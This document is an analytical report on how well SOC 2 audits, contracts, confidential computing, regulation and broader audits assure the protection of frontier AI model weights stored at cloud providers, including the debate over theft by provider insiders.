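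An outside researcher could open an AWS account, accept the agreement and read AWS's SOC 2 report, but would still lack the AI company's report and could not publish AWS's test results. A customer with both reports might discover that the AI company's CSOCs didn't match anything its provider's auditor had tested. The customer could then complain to the AI company or switch to another one, but it generally couldn't publish the details.

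AI companies could improve this by publishing their own CSOCs, the names of their providers and the dates of the provider reports they have reviewed. This would not release anyone else's confidential information. Outsiders could then compare the list with the public SOC 3 reports, as they already can for METR.

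## Which protections of model weights remain unattested

Suppose a customer of Halden, the imaginary AI company that runs on Brandt Cloud, obtains both companies' SOC 2 reports. The customer finds a tested control for everything Halden assumed about Brandt, no exceptions, and no gap between the periods they cover. Some protections of Halden's model weights would still lack evidence. The table lists the cloud's layers from the building upward, with the company in charge of each layer, the SOC 2 report that could cover it, and what a reader still wouldn't know.

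| Layer | Who runs it | Report that could cover it | What a reader still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and discarded disks | The provider, sometimes with a landlord | The provider's or the landlord's | Whether one customer's site or cluster differs from the rest |
| Chips and firmware | Chip makers design them, and the provider installs and updates them | The provider's, for handling and updates | How secure the chip maker is, and how well a machine resists someone who can open it |
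| Host software that separates customers | The provider | The provider's | Whether it has flaws that nobody has found |
| Access by the provider's staff | The provider | The provider's | What senior staff could do if they acted together |
| Encryption keys | The provider runs the service, and the AI company decides who may use each key | Both | Whether the AI company chose safe settings for the weights |
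| Administration and login system | The provider runs it, and the AI company assigns permissions | Both | Whether the AI company turned on the stronger options |
| Storage and network | The provider runs them, and the AI company sets the limits | Both | Whether the limits apply to every copy of the weights |

SOC 2 reports cover the chips least. Firmware, the software built into a chip or circuit board, runs before anything the provider or its customer installs. Brandt's auditor can test whether Brandt checks firmware updates before installing them. But the chip maker is probably an ordinary vendor to Brandt, so Brandt's report would cover only how Brandt supervises that vendor. Google and Amazon design some of their own accelerators, so more of the chip work happens inside the provider's company, though not necessarily inside the system its auditor examines.

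For the host software, a good test result is evidence of a careful process. The auditor checks that a second engineer approved each sampled change and that someone ran the scheduled security tests. The auditor doesn't search the code for flaws, so a flaw that all of Brandt's engineers missed would not appear in the report.

A weakness in one layer can undo good controls in the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organization by a part examined in isolation. Readers of a carve-out report can easily make this error, because they learn a lot about Halden's access reviews and almost nothing about the software that enforces them.

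The gaps in the table have different causes. The evidence for some controls appears only in the cloud provider's report. Other controls depend on settings that each company relies on the other to manage. The table also includes protections that neither company has promised, so neither auditor had a reason to examine them.

### Controls tested only in the provider's report

Only Brandt's auditor tests the locks, the destruction of disks, the changes to host software and the rules on staff access. This gap is the easiest to close, since a business customer can usually get the provider's report. The main danger is that the customer won't know what to look for, because a list of assumed controls can be as short as METR's, which has two items.

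The provider's evidence also concerns its cloud as a whole, and the machines that hold one company's weights may be a small part of it. Suppose 2 percent of Brandt's machines serve Halden, and the auditor picks 25 machines at random to check that their firmware is up to date. The chance that at least one of them is Halden's is:

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

In six out of ten such audits, the auditor would not examine any machine that served Halden. If Brandt treats all its machines alike, this hardly matters, because the sampled ones are fair evidence about the rest. But they are poor evidence about Halden's cluster if Brandt built it in a hurry, with a new type of machine and newly hired technicians.

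According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding capacity from compute providers whose security varies in maturity. SOC 2 opinions reveal little about these differences because the criteria are so broad.

### Settings where each side relies on the other

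Suppose Brandt, a cloud provider, lets customers require their approval before any support engineer can access their storage. Brandt's auditor turns this option on in a test account and confirms that it blocks an unapproved engineer. The auditor for Halden, an AI company that uses Brandt, checks that Halden reviews its own employees' access every quarter. Both controls pass, but Halden never turned the option on for the account that holds the weights. Brandt left that setting to Halden, which was relying on Brandt to control Brandt's engineers.

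The same gap can affect encryption keys. Brandt's report might show that its key service releases a key only to the accounts on that key's access list, but not whether Halden kept the list for the weights short. Neither report has evidence of that unless Halden has a control for reviewing the list and its auditor tested the control.

Anthropic has published enough detail to show how many protections can depend on both companies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes ten notable controls over its model weights. Some of them, such as the rule that only approved programs may run on employees' devices, have little to do with the cloud. But about half would seem to need the provider's software when the weights are on rented machines:

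- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments
- rules that stop anyone from writing weights to unapproved storage
- hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts
- separation between more and less sensitive networks
- refusal of sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations

For the storage rules, Anthropic confirms that it uses the cloud's own tools for enforcing policies.

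Limiting outgoing data slows the theft of model weights. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte weights file in about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the copy would take about 22 hours, which gives a security team a reasonable chance to notice. (These speeds are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't give its own.) The AI company has to set the limit and the provider's network has to apply it, so a customer would need a test result from each company's report for every network the weights could leave through.

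Outsiders can't tell how complete such controls are. In the August version of the list, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The redactions are a sensible precaution against thieves.

### The weights as the cloud's customer data

An auditor judges controls against a company's commitments, so it matters who has promised to protect the model weights. AI companies' promises to customers are mostly about the customers' own data. In the security measures for its services agreement, OpenAI (2024) promises to keep each customer's data separate, to review requests for access to the services that store it, and to have written contracts that require suppliers to protect it. The document doesn't mention model weights. Its physical security promises, which include guards, cameras and badge readers, apply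 to "OpenAI facilities" and don't mention a cloud provider's data centers.

Some of these measures would protect the weights anyway. OpenAI promises to encrypt data in its production datastores and to limit which employees can access the environment that runs its services. It also mentions preventing unauthorized copying of "data" without always saying whose, so a reader could argue that this includes the weights. But if a thief copied the weights and touched nothing belonging to customers, a customer would have difficulty showing that OpenAI had broken a promise to them.

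Anthropic's public statements go a little further. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic promises to treat customers' content as confidential and says that "two-party controls" protect its models. It also requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to undergo independent security audits and hold recognized certifications. Management could use such public statements as service commitments in a SOC 2 examination, but it doesn't have to. The vendor requirement may add little new evidence, because a hyperscaler could presumably meet it with its existing general SOC 2 report.

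A cloud provider such as AWS counts the AI company as a customer and the model weights as customer data, so AWS's commitment to protect its customers' content covers the weights. The AI company's own auditor may have had no such commitment to test controls against. A reader worried about theft of the model may therefore learn more from the cloud provider's report than from the AI company's.

AWS promises to protect the weights only as it protects any other customer's files, and its auditor didn't have to consider whether a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce should get more protection. AWS makes this promise to the AI company, so the AI company's customers can't enforce it. The promise also doesn't clearly cover a copy of the model inside Amazon Bedrock, where AWS excludes foundation models from the design of its controls. For Azure and Google Cloud, a reader would have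 to check how each defines customer data.

### Protections that neither company promised

When a company promises to restrict unauthorized access, its auditor examines the specific controls that management lists for achieving that. If Brandt lists no control against tampering with a running accelerator, its auditor has to judge whether the other controls are enough. The trust services criteria don't mention accelerators, so the auditor could easily accept the usual locks and background checks.

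This matters most for weights in use. Both companies may promise to encrypt stored files, but accelerators ordinarily work on decrypted weights, and encryption during computation is a separate measure. Brandt's general promise to protect customer data doesn't commit it to any particular level of resistance against a skilled attacker with physical access to a machine, and Halden's customers have not asked for such a commitment. Neither company has promised to detect the copying of weights from an accelerator's memory, which might leave no record in Halden's logs.

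AI companies make promises about protecting their model weights in published safety policies, which their SOC 2 auditors may never consider. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks from their models, and identifies the security of model weights as a common element. These policies can have legal force. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's framework for complying with that law covers how it protects weights.

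Testing such a promise might be difficult anyway, because an auditor needs something fairly definite to test against. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18 percent. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether companies have kept them. The scores measure only what the companies wrote down, not what they do.

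Developers also use SOC 2 to support their safety policies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, lists SOC 2 among the existing standards that the company's security for powerful models should follow where appropriate. This is reasonable for basic controls, but it doesn't bring the policy's promises about weights into the SOC 2 examination.

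### Which thieves the developers plan for

RAND's scale for the security of weights has one level for each of the five categories of attacker in its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who look for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. the standard operations of leading state hacking programs
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states

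In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgment that the highest level is "currently not possible".

Someone at a cloud provider could belong to several of these categories. A technician who steals a disk is an insider, but at the supplier rather than the AI company. A foreign intelligence service might also recruit that technician. The provider's management fits the categories less well because it already controls the machines and would not have to break in.

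Anthropic is the best-documented case and scored highest, at 34 percent, in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. Version 2.2 of its RSP, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, required its more capable models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. State programs that specifically target Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten other groups with comparable resources.

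Anthropic's policy also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, according to Anthropic's history of its changes. The broader exclusion could cover a cloud provider's technicians, who have access to machines that process weights, but only if another company's employee can count as an insider. Anthropic repeated the definition in its February 2026 risk report without clarifying whether they can.

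Anthropic plans for attacks through its suppliers. Version 2.2 required it to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, and the February report lists physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure as threats. But many of the ten controls in that report restrict Anthropic's own accounts by checking who is logging in, from which device and from where. Someone at the provider with access to the host software or the hardware might not need an Anthropic account to reach the weights.

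Anthropic also asks more of the industry than it has achieved itself. It recommends that developers keep the risk from stolen weights low "even if malicious insiders have high levels of access", as the blogger Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's own protections still do not cover such insiders. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company acknowledges this and maintains that no frontier developer can yet stop both these insiders and the most capable state hackers.

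### Could the cloud provider be the thief?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. The argument has four premises:

1. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic committed to protecting its weights from corporate espionage teams, including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
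2. Those three companies hold copies of the weights in many ordinary data centers.
3. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team at one of them would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in its cloud environments as everywhere else, with no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that theft by a provider's executives was out of scope because of the May 2025 change on sophisticated insiders. Both answers can be true, since a company can apply the same protections everywhere without designing them to stop a provider's executives.

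Much of the dispute was about the word "insider". Karnofsky thought it naturally included people at partner companies with authorized access, and pointed to a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's employees or at most its contractors, and estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threats the policy protects against, instead of 50 to 100. The text supports Habryka's reading, because Anthropic defined the types of insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees". Karnofsky was not persuaded but said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

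Karnofsky then narrowed the exclusion. He had taken sophisticated insiders to be people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems". He thought partner employees who could reach the machines but lacked that authorization were in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka doubted that the providers' security was as good as Karnofsky believed.

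The general premise about location is well supported. Anthropic lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure among the places where it serves its main commercial models. Habryka inferred the number of data centers from the regions where customers can use Claude. This is weaker evidence because a provider can accept a request in one region and run the model in another. Habryka also guessed that the data centers take no special precautions for the weights. Clinton declined to discuss specific partnerships, so the guess remains unconfirmed.

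Executive approval is the least likely step. Karnofsky doubted that the three companies have teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would agree to such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that at least one of the companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. He compared the idea to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which executives also had strong reasons to avoid.

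In an exchange with Max Hodak on Twitter, Habryka gave an example of when theft might be profitable. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, and stealing a competitor's weights would raise its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.10 × 30, or 3 percent of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the theft has a positive expected value as long as getting caught would cost less than 30 percent of the company's value. Hodak objected that this is the wrong way to think about it, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony and the executives could go to prison. That is a strong objection for most executives, but the calculation still shows how the temptation grows as models become more valuable.

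The last premise, about extracting the weights, is technical. One commenter replied that physical access to a room is different from access to the data in it. The commenter wrote that AWS designed its Nitro System so that no employee can access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. This is good evidence that an AWS employee couldn't simply log in to a customer's machine, but weaker evidence that a skilled team able to modify the hardware couldn't reach the data. It also doesn't apply directly to Google or Microsoft.

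Habryka based the premise partly on a paper in which Anthropic described what data centers would need to protect models from such attacks. Habryka thought most of those measures were not standard practice. That suggests a real weakness, but a list of measures doesn't show which ones Anthropic's providers already had. Habryka was also not certain, and called it only a guess that Microsoft's data centers are less secure than the other two companies'.

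The accusation that Anthropic broke its policy therefore depends on disputed wording and unpublished facts, and it concerns a version that Anthropic has since replaced. The more general claim, that weights are no safer than the compute provider, holds up better. It would fail only if the AI company could keep the weights secret from the provider even while the model was running. With several providers, the claim is even too generous. If the yearly chances of a theft at three providers were 1, 1 and 5 percent, and the risks were unrelated, the chance of at least one theft would be:

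1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.07

That is higher than the risk at the weakest provider, because a thief needs only one copy.

Excluding insiders can also weaken protection against outsiders. Another commenter pointed out that criminals often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If the threat model includes criminal gangs but excludes the provider's engineers, it is unclear how well the AI company would be protected from a gang that took over an engineer's account.

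For a cloud provider's SOC 2 report, an auditor tests background checks, access approvals and logs, which make theft harder for an engineer acting alone or a criminal using that engineer's account. The report is much weaker evidence of protection against theft by the executives in Habryka's argument, because they can overrule the people who operate the controls and because the auditor relies on management to describe the system and disclose its failures.

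## Other ways to get assurance over the cloud layer

An AI company that can't get its cloud provider into an inclusive SOC 2 report can gather other evidence about the provider's controls. It can publish some on its own. The rest depends on its contract with the provider, the chips it rents, or the work of regulators and other auditors.

### Publishing the full list and the match

Fuller disclosure is the cheapest option. DC 7 sets a minimum for what management must disclose about a carved-out provider, and management can go beyond it. Halden, the imaginary AI company on Brandt Cloud, could name Brandt publicly, list a complementary subservice organization control (CSOC) for every layer its model weights depend on, and add the result of matching each one to Brandt's own report:

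| Layer | What Halden assumes | Tested in Brandt's latest report? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Brandt cancels technicians' badges within a day of their departure | Yes |
| Firmware | Brandt installs only updates signed by the chip maker | For servers, but not for accelerators |
| Host software | A second engineer approves every change | Yes |
| Provider's staff | No engineer can open Halden's storage or memory without Halden's approval | For storage, but not for memory |
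| Network | Brandt enforces Halden's limit on outgoing data | No |

The last row is probably the most useful to a customer, who would otherwise need both reports and several hours to discover that nobody had tested the limit. Halden can produce the table with little extra effort because a careful yearly review of Brandt's report involves the same work. Halden could also make the matching one of its own controls, so that its auditor would inspect the record.

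Brandt's confidentiality terms might not let Halden publish the third column, since even a "yes" reveals something about a restricted report. A thief could also use the column to work out where to look. Halden could publish the first two columns and give the third to customers who have their own agreement with Brandt.

A longer list can also hurt sales, because customers who don't know how to read the assumptions may think a competitor that lists two vague ones is safer.

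Halden could go further and promise customers that it will protect its model weights from copying, including by its suppliers' staff. If management made this a service commitment, the auditor would have to judge the controls against it. Management may hesitate to make a promise that could keep it from getting a clean opinion.

But disclosure doesn't add any tests of Brandt. The limit on outgoing data would remain untested until Brandt's auditor examined it or Halden found another way to check it.

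### What a contract can add

EU law requires banks' contracts with important technology suppliers to include audit rights. An AI company usually has to negotiate for them. The most useful audit right would let Halden send experts of its choice, at short notice, to inspect and test the machines that hold its model weights. These experts could check the accelerators for added devices, which a SOC 2 auditor has no particular reason to do.

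Halden's right to inspect Brandt provides evidence only if Halden uses it. Halden's auditor could check whether Halden carried out the inspections and followed up on the findings, which would give customers some indirect assurance. The inspection report would normally stay between Halden and Brandt.

The contract can also limit what Brandt's staff may do. It could require Brandt to get Halden's approval before an engineer works on a machine that holds weights, have a second person present, and log every visit. Halden could compare the log with the repairs it knows about and ask about any extra entries. But Brandt's systems produce the log, so an insider with enough control over them might be able to remove an entry.

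Halden would need to draft the clause on security incidents carefully. European data protection law requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data without undue delay. Model weights aren't usually treated as personal data, so Halden can't count on this rule if someone steals them.

A clause that covers only confirmed access to Halden's files would also be too narrow. In the Midnight Blizzard intrusion at Microsoft, the attackers took passwords and source code, which could have helped them reach customers later. Halden should ask Brandt for notice of any intrusion into systems that an attacker could use to reach Halden's machines. Brandt might resist because it would have to warn customers before it knew what had happened, and each warning could leak.

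Contracts with cloud providers give the least protection after a theft, because providers commonly cap their liability and compensation wouldn't recover a copied file. The AI company's customers and the public rarely see the terms, although a listed company may have to file a major contract with the securities regulator, often with sensitive parts redacted.

### How confidential computing withholds the key

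VentureBeat contrasts relying on a cloud provider's contractual promises with cryptographic verification, which NVIDIA offers through confidential computing. Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, when disk encryption no longer helps. It creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the provider's own software can't read.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the main steps for its accelerators. Applied to Halden's weights, the process would go roughly like this:

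1. At the factory, the chip maker builds a private signing key into each accelerator. Software can't read this key. The main processor has its own secret for the same purpose.
2. Halden uploads its weights to Brandt in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
3. Brandt starts a confidential virtual machine for Halden. The main processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so Brandt's host software sees only scrambled data.
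4. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a measurement of the firmware and software it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit.
5. Halden's key service sends the machine a fresh random number. The hardware puts this number and the measurement into a report and signs it.
6. A verifier checks the signatures on the reports from the processor and the accelerators, and compares the measurements with approved values.
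7. If everything matches, the key service sends the decryption key to the protected machine, which decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted connection.

Steps 4 to 6 are called remote attestation. The random number prevents a thief from reusing an old report from a machine that was sound last month. The rule for releasing the key is:

release the key only if the signature is valid, the measurement is approved and the random number is fresh

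If a Brandt engineer changes the host software to copy the virtual machine's memory, the engineer gets only encrypted data. If the engineer instead adds a copying program to Halden's virtual machine before it starts, the measurement changes and the key service does not send the key. Brandt can still switch the machine off, so confidential computing protects the secrecy of the weights but not their availability.

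The accelerator's own memory may not be encrypted. NVIDIA's H100, for example, instead blocks outside access to the memory inside its package. That is a reasonable defense against the host software, and physically reading that memory would take much more skill than removing a disk.

Halden's SOC 2 auditor can also test part of this arrangement. Halden operates the rule for releasing the key, so the auditor could start a machine with altered software and confirm that it doesn't receive the key. The AI company thus replaces part of an assumption about its provider with a control of its own.

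### Which accelerators and clouds support it

Confidential computing was of little use for frontier models until recently because it covered too few accelerators at once. When Microsoft made H100 machines with this protection generally available on Azure, *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) recommended them for small and medium models, such as the speech recognition model Whisper. According to NVIDIA's release notes for that generation, the standard mode allows only one accelerator per confidential machine. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with one terabyte of weights would need at least 13. A second mode allows several accelerators but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted.

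The options have improved, although the position of some widely used hardware is unclear:

| Hardware | Largest protected group | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | One accelerator, or several with unencrypted traffic between them | Available on Azure and in Google's Confidential Space |
| NVIDIA HGX B200 and B300 | Eight accelerators with encrypted links | Supported by NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 | Unclear | NVIDIA's public information conflicts |
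| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 accelerators | Racks running at several clouds since July |
| Google TPU 8tx | Not announced | "Coming soon" in mid-November |

Eight B200 accelerators have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough for the one-terabyte model and some working space. A larger model, or one that a company spreads over many servers for speed, also needs protected connections between servers.

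The protection seems to slow models only modestly. NVIDIA ran an open model with 397 billion parameters on B300 accelerators, with and without the protection. Throughput was between 1 and 7.5 percent lower with it on, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. At 7.5 percent, a company would need 1 / (1 − 0.075) ≈ 1.08 times as many machines for the same output. If it spends $1 billion a year on serving its model, that is about $80 million more. The throughput figures are the vendor's own and cover a single model, so a company should repeat the test on its own system.

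It is unclear whether NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300, which combine its accelerators with its Grace processor, often in racks of 72 accelerators, support confidential computing. A reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* explains that NVIDIA fixed Grace's design too early to include the confidential computing feature of Arm, which licenses the processor architecture. In another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, someone asks whether missing support affects all chips of this family, including the GB200, and is told that it affects only a small desktop chip. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 but neither the GB200 nor the GB300. However, it also omits the B300, on which NVIDIA ran its own test, so the list may not be complete. A company that rents these racks should ask its provider to confirm in writing whether they support confidential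 computing.

Vera Rubin is the most important of these systems for frontier models. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the system protects a whole rack, including the connections between its chips. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure and Oracle by July. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reported that OpenAI planned to adopt the system at scale in the third quarter. Even if OpenAI buys the racks, it may not run them in confidential mode, and the system protects the weights only when that mode is on.

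In May, NVIDIA named eleven clouds as adopters of its confidential computing, and Azure was the only one of the three hyperscalers among them. The list is incomplete, because Google uses the technology with other NVIDIA chips. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Google's Confidential Space supports the H100's generation and that machines with a smaller Blackwell accelerator were in preview. For AWS, which is also not on the list, the main public evidence is still the design of its Nitro System, which AWS built to keep its own employees out of customers' machines.

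Many AI companies also use Google's own accelerators. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 customers for these chips, including frontier AI companies. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* presents only the new 8tx as optimized for confidential inference, and customers could not yet rent it in mid-November. An AI company that protects its weights on NVIDIA's chips may therefore still keep a copy on Google's without that protection.

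### What attestation leaves to trust

Attestation shows that a machine started with approved software, but that software may still have flaws. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at startup. If an attacker uses a bug to break into Halden's program an hour later, the startup report is still valid and the weights are already decrypted.

It also gives a lot of power to whoever approves the measurements. A Halden engineer who can add a value to the approved list can approve a program that copies the weights. If Brandt runs both the verifier and the key service, Halden is relying on Brandt again, although someone would at least have to tamper with those services to produce a false approval. Google's customers can rely less on Google by having Intel check the attestation before they release a key, according to Lugani and Narjala. They would then rely on Intel, which also makes some of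 the processors being checked.

Physical attacks are a more serious limit for anyone worried about the provider itself. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted signing keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections. An attacker could use such a key to forge an attestation report, which the researchers showed could also undermine NVIDIA's protection. Intel and AMD consider this kind of physical attack outside the scope of their protections.

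NVIDIA's claim that attestation ensures a "tamper-proof" system is therefore too strong when an attacker can open the machine. If Halden accepts a report from any genuine chip, an attacker could also extract a key from a server they own and try to impersonate a protected machine at Brandt. Halden can limit this risk by accepting reports only from particular chips, but it then relies on Brandt's records of which chips are in Brandt's buildings.

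Confidential computing and the provider's SOC 2 report work best together because they cover different risks. Attestation greatly reduces the need to trust the host software, and the provider's auditor tests the physical controls, such as guards and badges, that keep attackers away from the hardware.

The scale of the newest systems creates a practical difficulty too. By VentureBeat's count, a Vera Rubin rack has 72 accelerators and 36 processors. If each of these 108 chips had a 0.1 percent chance of failing the check because of an unexpected firmware version, the chance of at least one failure when the rack started would be:

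1 − 0.999¹⁰⁸ ≈ 0.10

If one start in ten failed (an illustrative rate), those failures would need attention, and operators under pressure might be tempted to loosen the rules. An auditor should therefore examine the exceptions to the key-release rule as well as the rule itself.

Customers don't automatically see any of this evidence, because the attestation reports go to the AI company. They can get some of it if the company lets their software check the server before sending a prompt. Lugani and Narjala describe open-source tools for this. Google and Apple have also worked together to run Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for processing its users' requests, on protected machines in Google Cloud. They developed an open-source host stack so that the software running beneath the service could be verified.

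Apple aims to protect users' data, not model weights, but the project shows that a hyperscaler will redesign part of its infrastructure for a large enough customer. An AI company could ask for something similar. Even then, a customer who verified one server would learn nothing about a backup, a training cluster or a copy at another cloud.

### Government checks on the cloud provider

Governments can examine cloud providers in ways that most customers can't. In the United States, federal agencies rely on FedRAMP, a program that assesses and authorizes cloud services. Under its established process, an assessor tests the provider against a list of controls drawn from a government standard. The list for the most sensitive unclassified data has about 400 controls. FedRAMP authorizations make it easier to compare providers because most of the controls are set for them, whereas in a SOC 2 examination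 each provider's management can choose its own.

Anyone can look up a service's status on the FedRAMP website, but the detailed evidence is mainly for government agencies. Agencies also receive regular updates after authorization, including information about known vulnerabilities.

FedRAMP is meant to protect government data, and an AI company may keep its weights in regions or services that its cloud provider's authorization doesn't cover. An AI company can also seek FedRAMP authorization for its own service, and its assessor can then rely on the cloud provider's existing authorization for controls such as physical security. This resembles a carve-out report, except that the government has also reviewed the provider's controls and an agency can request both sets of evidence.

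The EU supervises some cloud providers directly under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, the law that also gives banks their audit rights. In November 2025 the European financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector. A supervisor can demand documents from them, inspect their premises and issue recommendations. A provider that refuses to cooperate with an investigation may have to pay up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

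These powers could extend to shared login and update systems, which a hyperscaler would be most reluctant to open to one customer's auditor. Better controls there would protect model weights as well as bank records. But the supervisors are looking for risks to European finance, and their detailed findings go to the provider and the financial authorities, so an AI company would learn little from them directly. To inspect sites outside the EU, where providers have many of their data centers, the supervisors also need the provider to consent and the other country not to object.

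### What the law requires for model weights

Laws on frontier AI deal with model weights more directly but place the duty on the developer. Brundage and colleagues rate information security as "fully included" in both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. That rating concerns which risks the texts cover, and the two differ a lot in how much they require of a developer.

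The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". A developer can't escape this duty by renting the infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the act, sets out what adequate security involves. Developers that sign it undertake, among other things, to:

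- keep a register of every device and location where they store the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
- use confidential computing, where appropriate, to protect them in use
- restrict physical access to the data centers that hold them and inspect those sites regularly

The code lets developers use other measures that achieve the same aims. Its list covers several layers that security CSOCs often omit, and the register would show where all the copies are. A developer on rented machines can inspect a data center only if the provider allows it, so the code gives the developer a good reason to demand that right in its contract. The code doesn't bind a company merely for hosting someone else's model. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, but as developers of their own models.

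Developers report on their security to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees much less. The code also calls for independent security reviews where appropriate. Customers could ask whether those reviews covered the cloud provider or whether the reviewers only read its SOC 2 report.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how they use cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security and puts no separate duty on the cloud provider that stores the weights. Developers may redact details from the published framework to protect their security.

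The two regimes differ most in what they require after a theft. Under the EU code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Under California's SB 53, unauthorized copying of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy could copy a model and use it quietly without triggering that provision. Under either regime, a developer can report a theft at its cloud provider only if it finds out, which again depends on the incident clause in its contract with the provider.

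### Audits that go beyond SOC 2

According to the comparison on the Department of Labor's website, the AICPA has a separate cybersecurity examination in which management is also responsible for third parties' controls. Investors and other general readers may use the resulting report.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a broader audit for AI companies. The auditor would examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and governance, for risks of weight theft, misuse, unintended behavior and social harms. The auditor would check the company's promises and also compare its practices with regulations and industry best practices, so a company could not avoid questions about its weights by promising customers nothing about them.

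The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system and limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Internal documents, computing records and staff across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
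| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost figures are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues assumed significant investment soon after January 2026 when they gave dates for the two highest levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

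A reader would learn little about the cloud provider from an audit at either of those levels. An auditor could spend months at Halden without entering one of Brandt's data centers. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence and can find basic security failures, but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

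AAL-3 gives the auditor authority to examine anything at the AI company, but Halden can't grant authority it doesn't have over Brandt's systems. The auditor also can't rule out compromised hardware at this level. AAL-4 is meant to address that through hardware attestation, short-notice inspections of facilities and tests that take sample chips apart to look for tampering. An AAL-4 audit would come closest to establishing whether a skilled insider at Brandt could steal the weights. But it would require far more cooperation from Brandt than an inclusive SOC 2 report, and getting that cooperation is already the obstacle to an inclusive report.

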